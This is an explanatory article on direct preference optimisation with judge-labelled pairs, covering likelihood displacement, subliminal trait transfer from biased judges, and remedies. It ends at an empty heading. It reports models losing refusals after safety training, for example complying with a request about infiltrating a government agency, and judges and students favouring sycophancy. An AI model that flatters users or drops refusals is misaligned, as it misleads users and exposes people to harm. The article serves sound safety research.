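# Direct preference optimisation on judge-selected pairs: when preference labels shift behaviour in an unintended direction

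## How a judge's choices become a training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers use DPO once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, to move its answers towards qualities such as helpfulness or caution, which people find easier to recognise in a comparison than to define as a rule. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on those predictions.

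The judge is the person or model that supplies the preference labels, and the student is the model being trained. The judge is supposed to pick the better of two answers by a standard the developer has set. But judges are now often language models with traits such as a taste for flattery or, in laboratory experiments, a professed love of cats. These traits can influence which answer the judge picks, even when neither answer has anything to do with them. In some experiments, the student then takes on the judge's trait. In others, it has moved away from the trait, or has not changed even though the trait was detectable in the labels.

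### Who labels the pairs

Early preference datasets came from human annotators. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale alternative. A model read a prompt, some written principles and two candidate answers, then picked the answer that better fitted the principles. Lower cost explains much of the later use of model labels. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from a model costs less than a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates about the practice, that human labels are high-noise and low-bias while model labels are low-noise and high-bias. Bias is more troublesome than noise for unintended traits, because random errors in 100,000 labels largely cancel, while a small consistent bias pushes in the same direction in every pair it affects.

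The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current method in detail. LLM-jp, a Japanese group that builds open models, sampled four answers to each prompt from its own partly trained model and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The group kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. Together with a small set of safety prompts, scored on a separate scale, this gave about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. LLM-jp also dropped any pair in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model being trained would not just learn to write longer answers. Developers can filter for length because they already suspect that judges favour it, but they can't write a filter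 for a bias they haven't thought of.

Pairing the best and worst of several samples creates a strong contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of the same name, found that such contrast was critical for any gain from DPO. Part of the model's preference data was built without judging individual answers, by treating a large model's answer as chosen and a very small model's as rejected. But when a judge's score mixes quality with some other trait, the highest- and lowest-scoring of four or five samples will tend to differ more in both respects than two samples drawn at random.

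DPO is no longer the usual choice at the leading companies. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert describes it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, and lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the 2025 models that used it or a close variant.

### The loss

DPO measures the student against a frozen copy of itself from before training, the reference model. Write p(y) for the probability that the student gives to an answer y, and q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens and usually a large negative number. The log-probability of one answer minus that of another is the margin. In the notation of Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*,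 the central quantity is ρ (rho), the student's margin less the reference model's:

ρ = [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)] − [log q(chosen) − log q(rejected)]

The loss, which training reduces step by step, is then

loss = −log σ(βρ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a positive constant that the developer sets. At the first step the student and the reference are identical, so ρ is zero for every pair, regardless of which answer the student favours.

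The formula descends from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the developer wants answers with a high reward r(y), but subtracts a penalty: β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. That problem has a known exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues started from it:

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

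Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log [p(y)/q(y)] + β log Z. Any student therefore implies a reward function, the one for which that student would be optimal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice, a judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward). Z would be impractical to compute for a real language model, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference, leaving βρ. Minimising −log σ(βρ) thus fits the student to the observed labels by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

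The exact solution also depends heavily on the starting model, because the reward only multiplies the probabilities that model already assigns. Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of some behaviour by 7.4, which is e². A student that began at even odds ends at 88%, while a student that began at 1% ends at 7%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is formally equivalent to a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This is why the probabilities and tendencies that a student has before preference training are called its base-model prior.

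The DPO loss retains the KL penalty only through β and the reference model. A large β keeps the student close to where it started, a small one lets it move further away, and the gradient shows why. For each pair, a training step pushes log p(chosen) up and log p(rejected) down with a strength of β · σ(−βρ). The factor σ(−βρ) is the pair's weight, which starts at one half, rises towards 1 if the student moves against the label, and shrinks towards 0 as ρ grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model's output degenerate.

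| ρ | Loss, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.798 | 0.55 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With β = 0.1, a single pair starts at ρ = 0 with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If training raises ρ to 2, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one grow 7.4-fold, but the loss falls only to 0.598 and the weight to 0.45, so the pair still affects training almost as much as it did at the start. At β = 0.5, the value LLM-jp used, the same rise in ρ nearly halves the weight, and by ρ = 20 the pair contributes almost nothing. Consistent with this, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) found that a DPO-trained model's option scores followed a misleading cue more often at β = 0.05 than at 0.1. No finite ρ brings the loss to zero, so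 how far the student finally moves also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends on the log-probabilities of the two answers only through their difference. Suppose a student starts with a log-probability of −40 for the chosen answer and −38 for the rejected one. Training might bring both to −39 or both to −43. Either way, the margin goes from −2 to 0, ρ is 2 and the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.598. But in the second case the chosen answer becomes twenty times less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, the probability that both answers lose must go to answers outside the pair, which the loss has no term for. Lambert shows this effect in a real training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened while the log-probability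 of the chosen answers drifted down.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an extreme three-answer example to show how bad the answers outside the training pairs can be. The third answer is far worse than the other two and has zero probability under the reference model, so pairs sampled from that model contain only the first two. A student can then improve its DPO loss while generally producing the third. The DPO loss on a finite set of pairs doesn't rule this out, whereas the KL-penalised objective would, because a reference probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any reward factor.

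Training on a pair also changes the probabilities of answers outside it, because a network produces all its answers from the same parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number θ, which sets their probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the first answer's probability therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best answer. With ten comparisons of each possible pair, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.48. A second run kept the judge's ranking of the answers and changed only the mix of pairs, using 50 comparisons between the first answer and the third and five of each other kind. The best answer's probability was then 0.21, lower than that of either other answer, and the average reward fell below that of the untrained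 model.

The toy case exaggerates the effect, because a real model has billions of parameters and far more room to treat answers separately. But the result of DPO still depends on the data as a whole. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO shifts the reference model's probability towards regions where chosen answers are denser than rejected ones. The shift can therefore favour any feature that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including one that neither the judge's instructions nor the developer's plans mention.

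### A trait in the labels and a trait in the student

An experiment on biased judges has to distinguish three questions. The first is whether the judge's trait leaves statistical evidence in its labels. If it does, there is a label signal, which an analyst could in principle find without training a model. The second is whether the student's behaviour changes after training on those labels. The third is whether that change is towards the judge's trait or away from it. Only a change towards the trait counts as behavioural transfer.

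A yes to the first question does not answer the other two, because the base-model prior, the value of β and the mix of pairs also affect the outcome. Even a judge that has a trait may produce only a weak signal in its labels. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, which used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, Kim and Choi (2026) trained some judges on comparisons between two animals. These judges kept their preference on new comparisons, but their scores for the student's text showed a much weaker trace of it than the scores from judges with a single favourite animal.

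That text consisted of invented words or numbers, which have no obvious connection to elephants. The choice follows from an earlier result in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to keep only numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy now showed a substantially stronger preference for owls. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on numbers from a model without the owl instruction.

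*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model picked "cat" in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats.

Cloud and colleagues called this transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data "subliminal learning". It failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano shifted the behaviour of another GPT-4.1 nano but not of Qwen2.5, so they probably carry patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden meaning that any model could learn. The group also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of a teacher moves a student with the same initial parameters towards that teacher. How far the effect extends in practice is disputed. *Subliminal Learning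 is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists positive results for GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

In all these experiments the teacher writes the training data, and a sequence of numbers can carry hundreds of bits of information about its author. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a trait could still pass to a student from a judge that writes none of the data. They had a neutral student write five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, then selected the best and the worst of the five. Once the two answers are fixed, the label adds only one bit of information, which identifies the chosen answer.

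The judge can convey somewhat more than one bit per pair, because it also chooses which two of the five answers enter the dataset. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst answer from five, so the judge's choice conveys at most 4.3 bits per prompt. This is still far less information than a teacher's text can provide. Any influence from the judge's choices has to build up over many pairs, and the DPO runs used up to 30,000.

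### Normal, swapped and control runs

To test whether the direction of the labels matters, Magistrali and colleagues trained several students from the same starting point. The normal run used the judge's labels unchanged. The swapped run exchanged the chosen and rejected labels in every pair and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and numbers. In the control run, the judge made its selection without the animal instruction.

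Let N be the change in some measure of the trait after normal training, and W the change after swapped training, both against the same baseline. Suppose each is the sum of a part that is the same under either labelling and a part that reverses with the labels. Then

shared shift = (N + W) / 2

label-dependent shift = (N − W) / 2

With a cat-loving judge, DPO shifted the students' preference for cats by +5.47 under normal labels and −7.87 under swapped labels, relative to the control. The shared shift is −1.20 and the label-dependent shift is +6.67, so most of the change depended on the labels.

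A developer who trains one model and compares it with its starting point measures only N, which doesn't separate the label-dependent effect from the shared one. A rise of 5 points could be all label-dependent, all shared, or a shared rise of 8 combined with a label-dependent fall of 3. In the last case, the labels reduced the trait, but the developer would conclude that they increased it.

Large shared shifts are common enough to be a practical concern. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, describes a case from reinforcement learning in which training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Possible explanations include a training rule that amplified the model's existing habits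 and prior exposure to the test questions. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse under the same training, so the base model's prior is probably part of the explanation.

In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 57.26% on mathematical reasoning after DPO training on pairs that preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones, and 56.63% after training on pairs that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. If we treat these as the normal and swapped-label runs, the label-dependent shift is half the difference between their scores, or about 0.3 points. This calculation doesn't need a baseline score, which would cancel out in the subtraction.

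The shared shift depends on the baseline, and control runs also teach a preference. In the experiment with the cat-loving judge, the control students learned to favour sequences to which an uninstructed model assigns high probability. Chance differences between runs are a further complication when the trait effect is small. Kim and Choi, who paired judges with two different animals instead of swapping labels, found that the movement common to both students varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the trait signal. They trained 8 to 28 pairs of students for each setting they analysed.

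The model size that the labels favour can matter even more than the baseline. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an Olmo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected to it. The rate was about 12% before DPO, 35% after DPO on pairs that always preferred the large model's answer to the small model's, and 0.6% after DPO with those labels reversed.

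In percentage points, N is +23 and W is −11.4, which gives a shared shift of +5.8 and a label-dependent shift of +17.2. But a rate of 12% cannot fall by more than 12 points, and the swapped run ended close to zero. On the log-odds scale, which has no lower limit, the shared shift is −0.9 and the label-dependent shift is +2.2. The labels had a large effect in the expected direction on both scales. The shared shift changes sign between the scales, so we cannot tell from the three rates whether training on these pairs would have made the model more or less compliant regardless of the labels.

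## Models that lost their refusals after training on preferred refusals

DPO can shift a model's behaviour in the wrong direction even when the labels are exactly what the developer wanted. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (October 2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests, and both then refused far fewer of them than before.

The models were Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests for testing refusals. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two answers, and the benchmark's own judge model classified each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, PairRM, a general-purpose model for ranking answers, chose between them. The group ran DPO on 85%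 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, cite a prompt asking how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, which Gemma refused before training and complied with afterwards. The usual trade-off between refusals and helpfulness can't explain the drop, because none of this training data rewarded being helpful.

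How PairRM ranked refusals doesn't explain the drop either, because the results were similar when Razin and colleagues broke the ties at random. Random labels on these pairs are equally likely to favour either response, so any shift that depends on those labels should largely cancel out. Most of the drop was therefore probably independent of the labels.

### How a chosen answer loses probability

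Razin and colleagues traced the drop to likelihood displacement, the fall in a chosen answer's probability that the DPO loss permits. Take a toy model that can give only three answers, trained with β = 1 to prefer "No" to "Never":

| Answer | Before training | After training | Another result with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
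| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

"No" and "Never" start out equally likely. After training, "No" is six times as likely as "Never", so ρ is log 6, or 1.79, and the loss is log(7/6), or 0.154. By this measure training has gone well, but the model now usually answers "Yes". The last column has the same odds and the same loss, although "No" has become much more likely there.

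Razin and colleagues showed in real models, using a single prompt and one-word answers, that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely and an answer with the opposite meaning more likely. The prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

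Displacement is sometimes harmless. Llama's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the rejected word was "No", but the probability went mainly to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The chosen word lost probability even though these tests used only one training example with one-word answers, and it also did so in models without the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on that fine-tuning, interference between many training examples or limited model capacity.

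This happens because of how a language model scores its next word. The network turns the text so far into an internal vector, a long list of numbers, and every word in the vocabulary also has a vector. A word's score is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point in the same direction, and the scores determine the probabilities. To favour "No" over "Never", a DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the two words' vectors. Features that the words share, such as expressing disagreement, largely cancel out of that difference.

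Suppose agreement is the only feature, and "Yes" has the value +1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. A step of one unit in this direction changes the score of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never" by −2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also adjusts the words' own vectors, which alone would raise the score of "No", so displacement happens only when the overlap between the two answers is strong enough to outweigh this effect.

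Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a similar condition for whole answers. Write c for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, the direction in which the model's parameters would move to raise it fastest, and r for the same gradient for the rejected answer. To a first approximation, one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

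chosen: |c|² − c·r

rejected: c·r − |r|²

Raising the chosen answer contributes |c|² to the change in its log-probability, and lowering the rejected answer subtracts c·r. If c has length 1, r has length 2 and their inner product is 1.6, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected one's by −2.4. Both answers become less likely, but the margin between them grows by 1.8. Since c·r cannot exceed the product of the lengths of c and r, the chosen answer can become less likely only if the rejected one has the longer gradient.

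### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score that flags risky pairs before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let A be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen answer, and B the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = A·B − |A|²

This score is Jian and colleagues' condition with the sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. The derivation assumes that training could adjust each internal vector freely, and it sets to one a group of varying coefficients that were mostly positive in practice. The score takes little compute because it needs only one pass of the model over the data.

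To test the score, the group trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, each from a different part of the CHES ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final internal vectors, did not predict the losses.

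In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. The group adjusted the score for length because a long rejected answer tends to raise it. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the data. But DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which might explain a smaller drop in refusal rates but not a rise.

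The filter had to discard at least 85% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Chen and colleagues object that the discarded pairs still contain useful information. Their alternative, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update, without minimising the DPO loss on the similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also argues for keeping difficult pairs, and reports better results on UltraFeedback than two existing remedies for displacement. The evidence for both methods comes from general measures of answer quality, so it doesn't show whether they would have preserved the refusals.

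### Where the lost probability goes

When DPO makes an answer less likely, the probability it loses can move to an answer the model already favoured. Jian and colleagues state a theorem about this for a single DPO step. If the chosen answer becomes less likely, the rejected one does too, and most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. If only the rejected answer becomes less likely, the probability can go to the chosen answer, the most likely one or both.

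They tested the theorem by asking a small Qwen model for 11 × 12. From 500 sampled responses, they used five correct ones as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected. They left out the model's most likely response, which was not a preferred one. During DPO, the correct responses became more likely, but so did the omitted response. The test therefore shows that DPO can make a response outside the pairs more likely, but it did not reproduce the drop in the chosen responses' probability seen in the refusal experiment.

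The theorem fits the refusal experiment less well. Both models refused most of the prompts before training, so the most likely answer to most of them was presumably a refusal, yet compliant answers became more likely. The analysis by Razin and colleagues allows for this. In their analysis, an answer's increase in probability also depends on how well its features match the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and two refusals may differ in ways that have little to do with refusing.

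Long answers add another way for a model to lose its refusals. Once the two answers diverge, DPO lowers the probability of each later word in the rejected answer, given the words before it. The chosen answer has different preceding words, so it gives DPO no word to raise in that context. Lowering one word's probability raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so a word at 0.7 gains seven times as much score as a word at 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the resulting concentration on already likely outputs the squeezing effect, and finds it stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable.

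*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model, using Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The average fell by 26.4 for rejected answers and 27.6 for unrelated answers, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely outputs.

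DPO can also reverse a preference. In the three-answer example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, DPO favoured a worse answer over the best one. This can happen even with clean labels, ample data and training that minimises the loss perfectly. It happens because the network cannot represent the true rewards exactly, so DPO fits the closest rewards the network can represent. In the same setting, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward. The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each answer in the dataset to account for the part of the reward that the network cannot fit.

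### Changing the loss

Most other remedies are meant to stop the rejected answer from dominating the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the imbalance with a chosen answer that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one at 0.1. If the rejected answer stays at 0.1, raising the chosen answer to its maximum of 0.9 increases the ratio between them only from 4 to 9. Lowering the rejected answer's probability towards zero increases the ratio without limit, so the DPO loss can approach its minimum almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer.

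One common remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues' models kept their refusals when trained with this term, though filtering raised refusal rates more. Cho and colleagues warn that the term's weight is hard to set. In their example, a weight of 0.1 left the loss behaving much like ordinary DPO, a weight of 1 worked well, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. Even at a weight of 1, with β = 0.1, the term's gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability is at least ten times as large as DPO's.

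Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting values, so driving that probability to zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. With an equal mixture, the two outcomes in the toy example no longer have the same loss. It is 0.560 when "Yes" wins and 0.308 when "No" wins. For a single pair whose loss falls at every step, an equal mixture also guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least half of its starting probability. The chosen answer, "No", could still fall from 0.40 to 0.30, because the resulting loss of 0.560 is below the initial 0.693.

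Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use a simpler method. They multiply the rejected answer's part of the loss by a factor f slightly below 1. They prove that one training step then leaves the chosen answer more likely than DPO would whenever the gradients of the two answers overlap positively. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked. However, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers is usually smaller than with DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, their Llama 3-8B model scored 6.51 with ordinary DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. Setting f to 1.05, which strengthens the push against rejected answers, soon made the model produce unreadable text.

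Mouiche and Bahi compared several such losses on Pythia-410M. Their own loss, Gate-DPO, penalises a rejected answer less once that answer has become very unlikely. The figures are changes in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed margin | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
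| Cal-DPO, which ties rewards to a fixed target | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO-Shift had the largest margin but barely reduced displacement, in contrast to the results of Yang and colleagues. The two groups used different models and data, and Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six passes over the data instead of one. The three methods that largely or wholly prevented the fall in the likelihood of chosen answers all had much smaller margins, so a large margin is an unreliable sign that training has worked.

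Another approach replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss can also be derived from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. The best model under that narrower penalty gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its starting probability if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. They derive their SquaredPO loss from a different penalty that does not force this decline.

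### Which remedies have safety results

The evidence for most of these loss functions comes from general benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on conversation quality and in head-to-head comparisons with DPO, and Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO on summaries and two chat benchmarks. AuxDPO's results cover knowledge questions and ranking good answers above bad ones. Jian and colleagues tested their method, which combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics and general instructions. With this method, a small Qwen model scored 49.3% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 35.4% after ordinary DPO. A model can improve on all of these tests while becoming more willing to answer harmful requests.

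Even the general gains may be fragile. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison from the same year in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for the number of tests.

Razin and colleagues measured refusals directly for three remedies. Filtering by CHES, adding the fine-tuning term, and replacing the models' own answers with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled answers from many models all prevented the drop.

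Choosing more distinct pairs is not always enough. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts and measured how often they gave seriously harmful answers to requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. The models were safest when trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several. Models trained on pairs that combined a stronger model's answer, such as GPT-4o's, with one of their own were much less safe.

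The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, probably because the student could tell the chosen and rejected answers apart by style without learning anything about safety. The outcome seems to depend on whether the chosen and rejected answers differ mainly in whether they refuse. Text from other models is not harmful in itself, since the human-labelled answers that worked for Razin and colleagues also came from many models.

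## Biased judges on ordinary conversations

The refusal experiments went wrong even though the labels expressed the preference the developers wanted. In other cases the labels are biased, sometimes in ways a careful reader could notice, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Telling the judge not to favour such answers doesn't always work. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the full text of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked it to rank answers by those principles. Gemma's rankings still favoured sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

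### Finding sycophancy in the rankings

In the sycophancy test, a user shares a poem or a mathematical solution and mentions liking or disliking it. Gemma wrote five pieces of feedback for each request, one for each rating from 1 to 5. It then ranked them by repeatedly picking the one that best fitted the constitution from those remaining.

A ranking doesn't reveal the reasons behind it, so the group built a reward model that people can read. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into a rubric of 329 behaviours, each with its own scoring scale, and the experiments used 89 of them. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores s on these behaviours:

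r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

The group estimated the weights w from about 800 rankings per model, covering sycophancy and three other topics. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It assumes that a judge fills each place in a ranking by picking from the remaining answers, each with a probability proportional to exp(r). A weight of 0.5 on sycophancy would mean that two extra points of sycophancy multiply an answer's odds of beating another by e, or about 2.7, if all other scores are equal.

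Sycophancy is hard to score from a single answer, because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore compares the answer with a fresh one to the same request with the user's opinion removed. If the user says they like a poem and the original answer rates it 5, but the fresh answer rates it 3, the original has shifted towards the user's opinion and receives a sycophancy score. A separate item covers shifts away from the user's opinion.

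The sycophancy weight was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. All three models had the same constitution, so its text did not determine the direction of the bias. However, each model also wrote most of its own candidate answers and scored them, so the three weights may reflect differences in writing and scoring as well as in judging.

Research on scientific question answering also suggests that instructions have limited influence on judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared human researchers with four language-model judges on 12,249 pairs of answers. Gemma and Qwen judges strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no significant length preference. Adding an instruction meant to reduce length bias left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged.

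The judges also favoured answers that cited a wider range of sources, although they could not open the sources. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the model judges, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. Hou and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. Checking a judge on a benchmark is not a complete safeguard. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's labels can drift on material outside the benchmark, and that models trained on those labels drift too.

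### Changing the weight

A developer can change the reward for sycophancy once it is an explicit number. Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for shifting towards or away from the user's opinion, then used the adjusted reward to select the best candidate answer for each of 1,000 texts. They trained each model on the selected answers with supervised fine-tuning, not DPO.

They measured how much higher a model rated the same text when the user liked it than when the user disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced this gap in all three models, including on written arguments, which were not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because errors in the sycophancy scores let some sycophantic answers through.

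A developer can also constrain the weights while estimating them. In a second version of the reward model, desirable behaviours could only have weights of zero or more, and undesirable ones weights of zero or less. Two items on political argument were exempt. Within these limits, the rankings still determined how much each behaviour mattered. If an undesirable behaviour's weight would otherwise be positive, like Gemma's on sycophancy, the constraint will usually set it to zero, which removes the direct reward without adding a penalty. The judge's preference could still have some influence through related items, such as care for the user's situation. Training with the constrained reward gave similar results.

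These experiments show that the weight on sycophancy influences the trained model. They don't show whether DPO on Gemma's original rankings would have made a student more sycophantic than before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses what decides the direction of such a change. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, it depends on the covariance between agreement with the user and the learned reward, measured over the base model's own answers. With the exact solution that DPO is derived from, and a large β, this gives

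change in agreement rate ≈ a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / β

Here a is the share of the base model's answers that agree with the user, m₁ is the average reward of those answers, and m₀ is the average reward of the rest. If a is 20%, m₁ − m₀ is 0.5 and β is 1, the rate of agreement rises by about 8 percentage points.

The averages m₁ and m₀ include every other difference between the two groups of answers. A judge that puts positive weight on sycophancy can still give agreeing answers a lower average reward if those answers also tend to be less accurate. Training would then reduce sycophancy. Conversely, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that even an unbiased judge can reinforce a bias that correlates with quality in the candidate answers.

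### How much of a visible bias reaches the student

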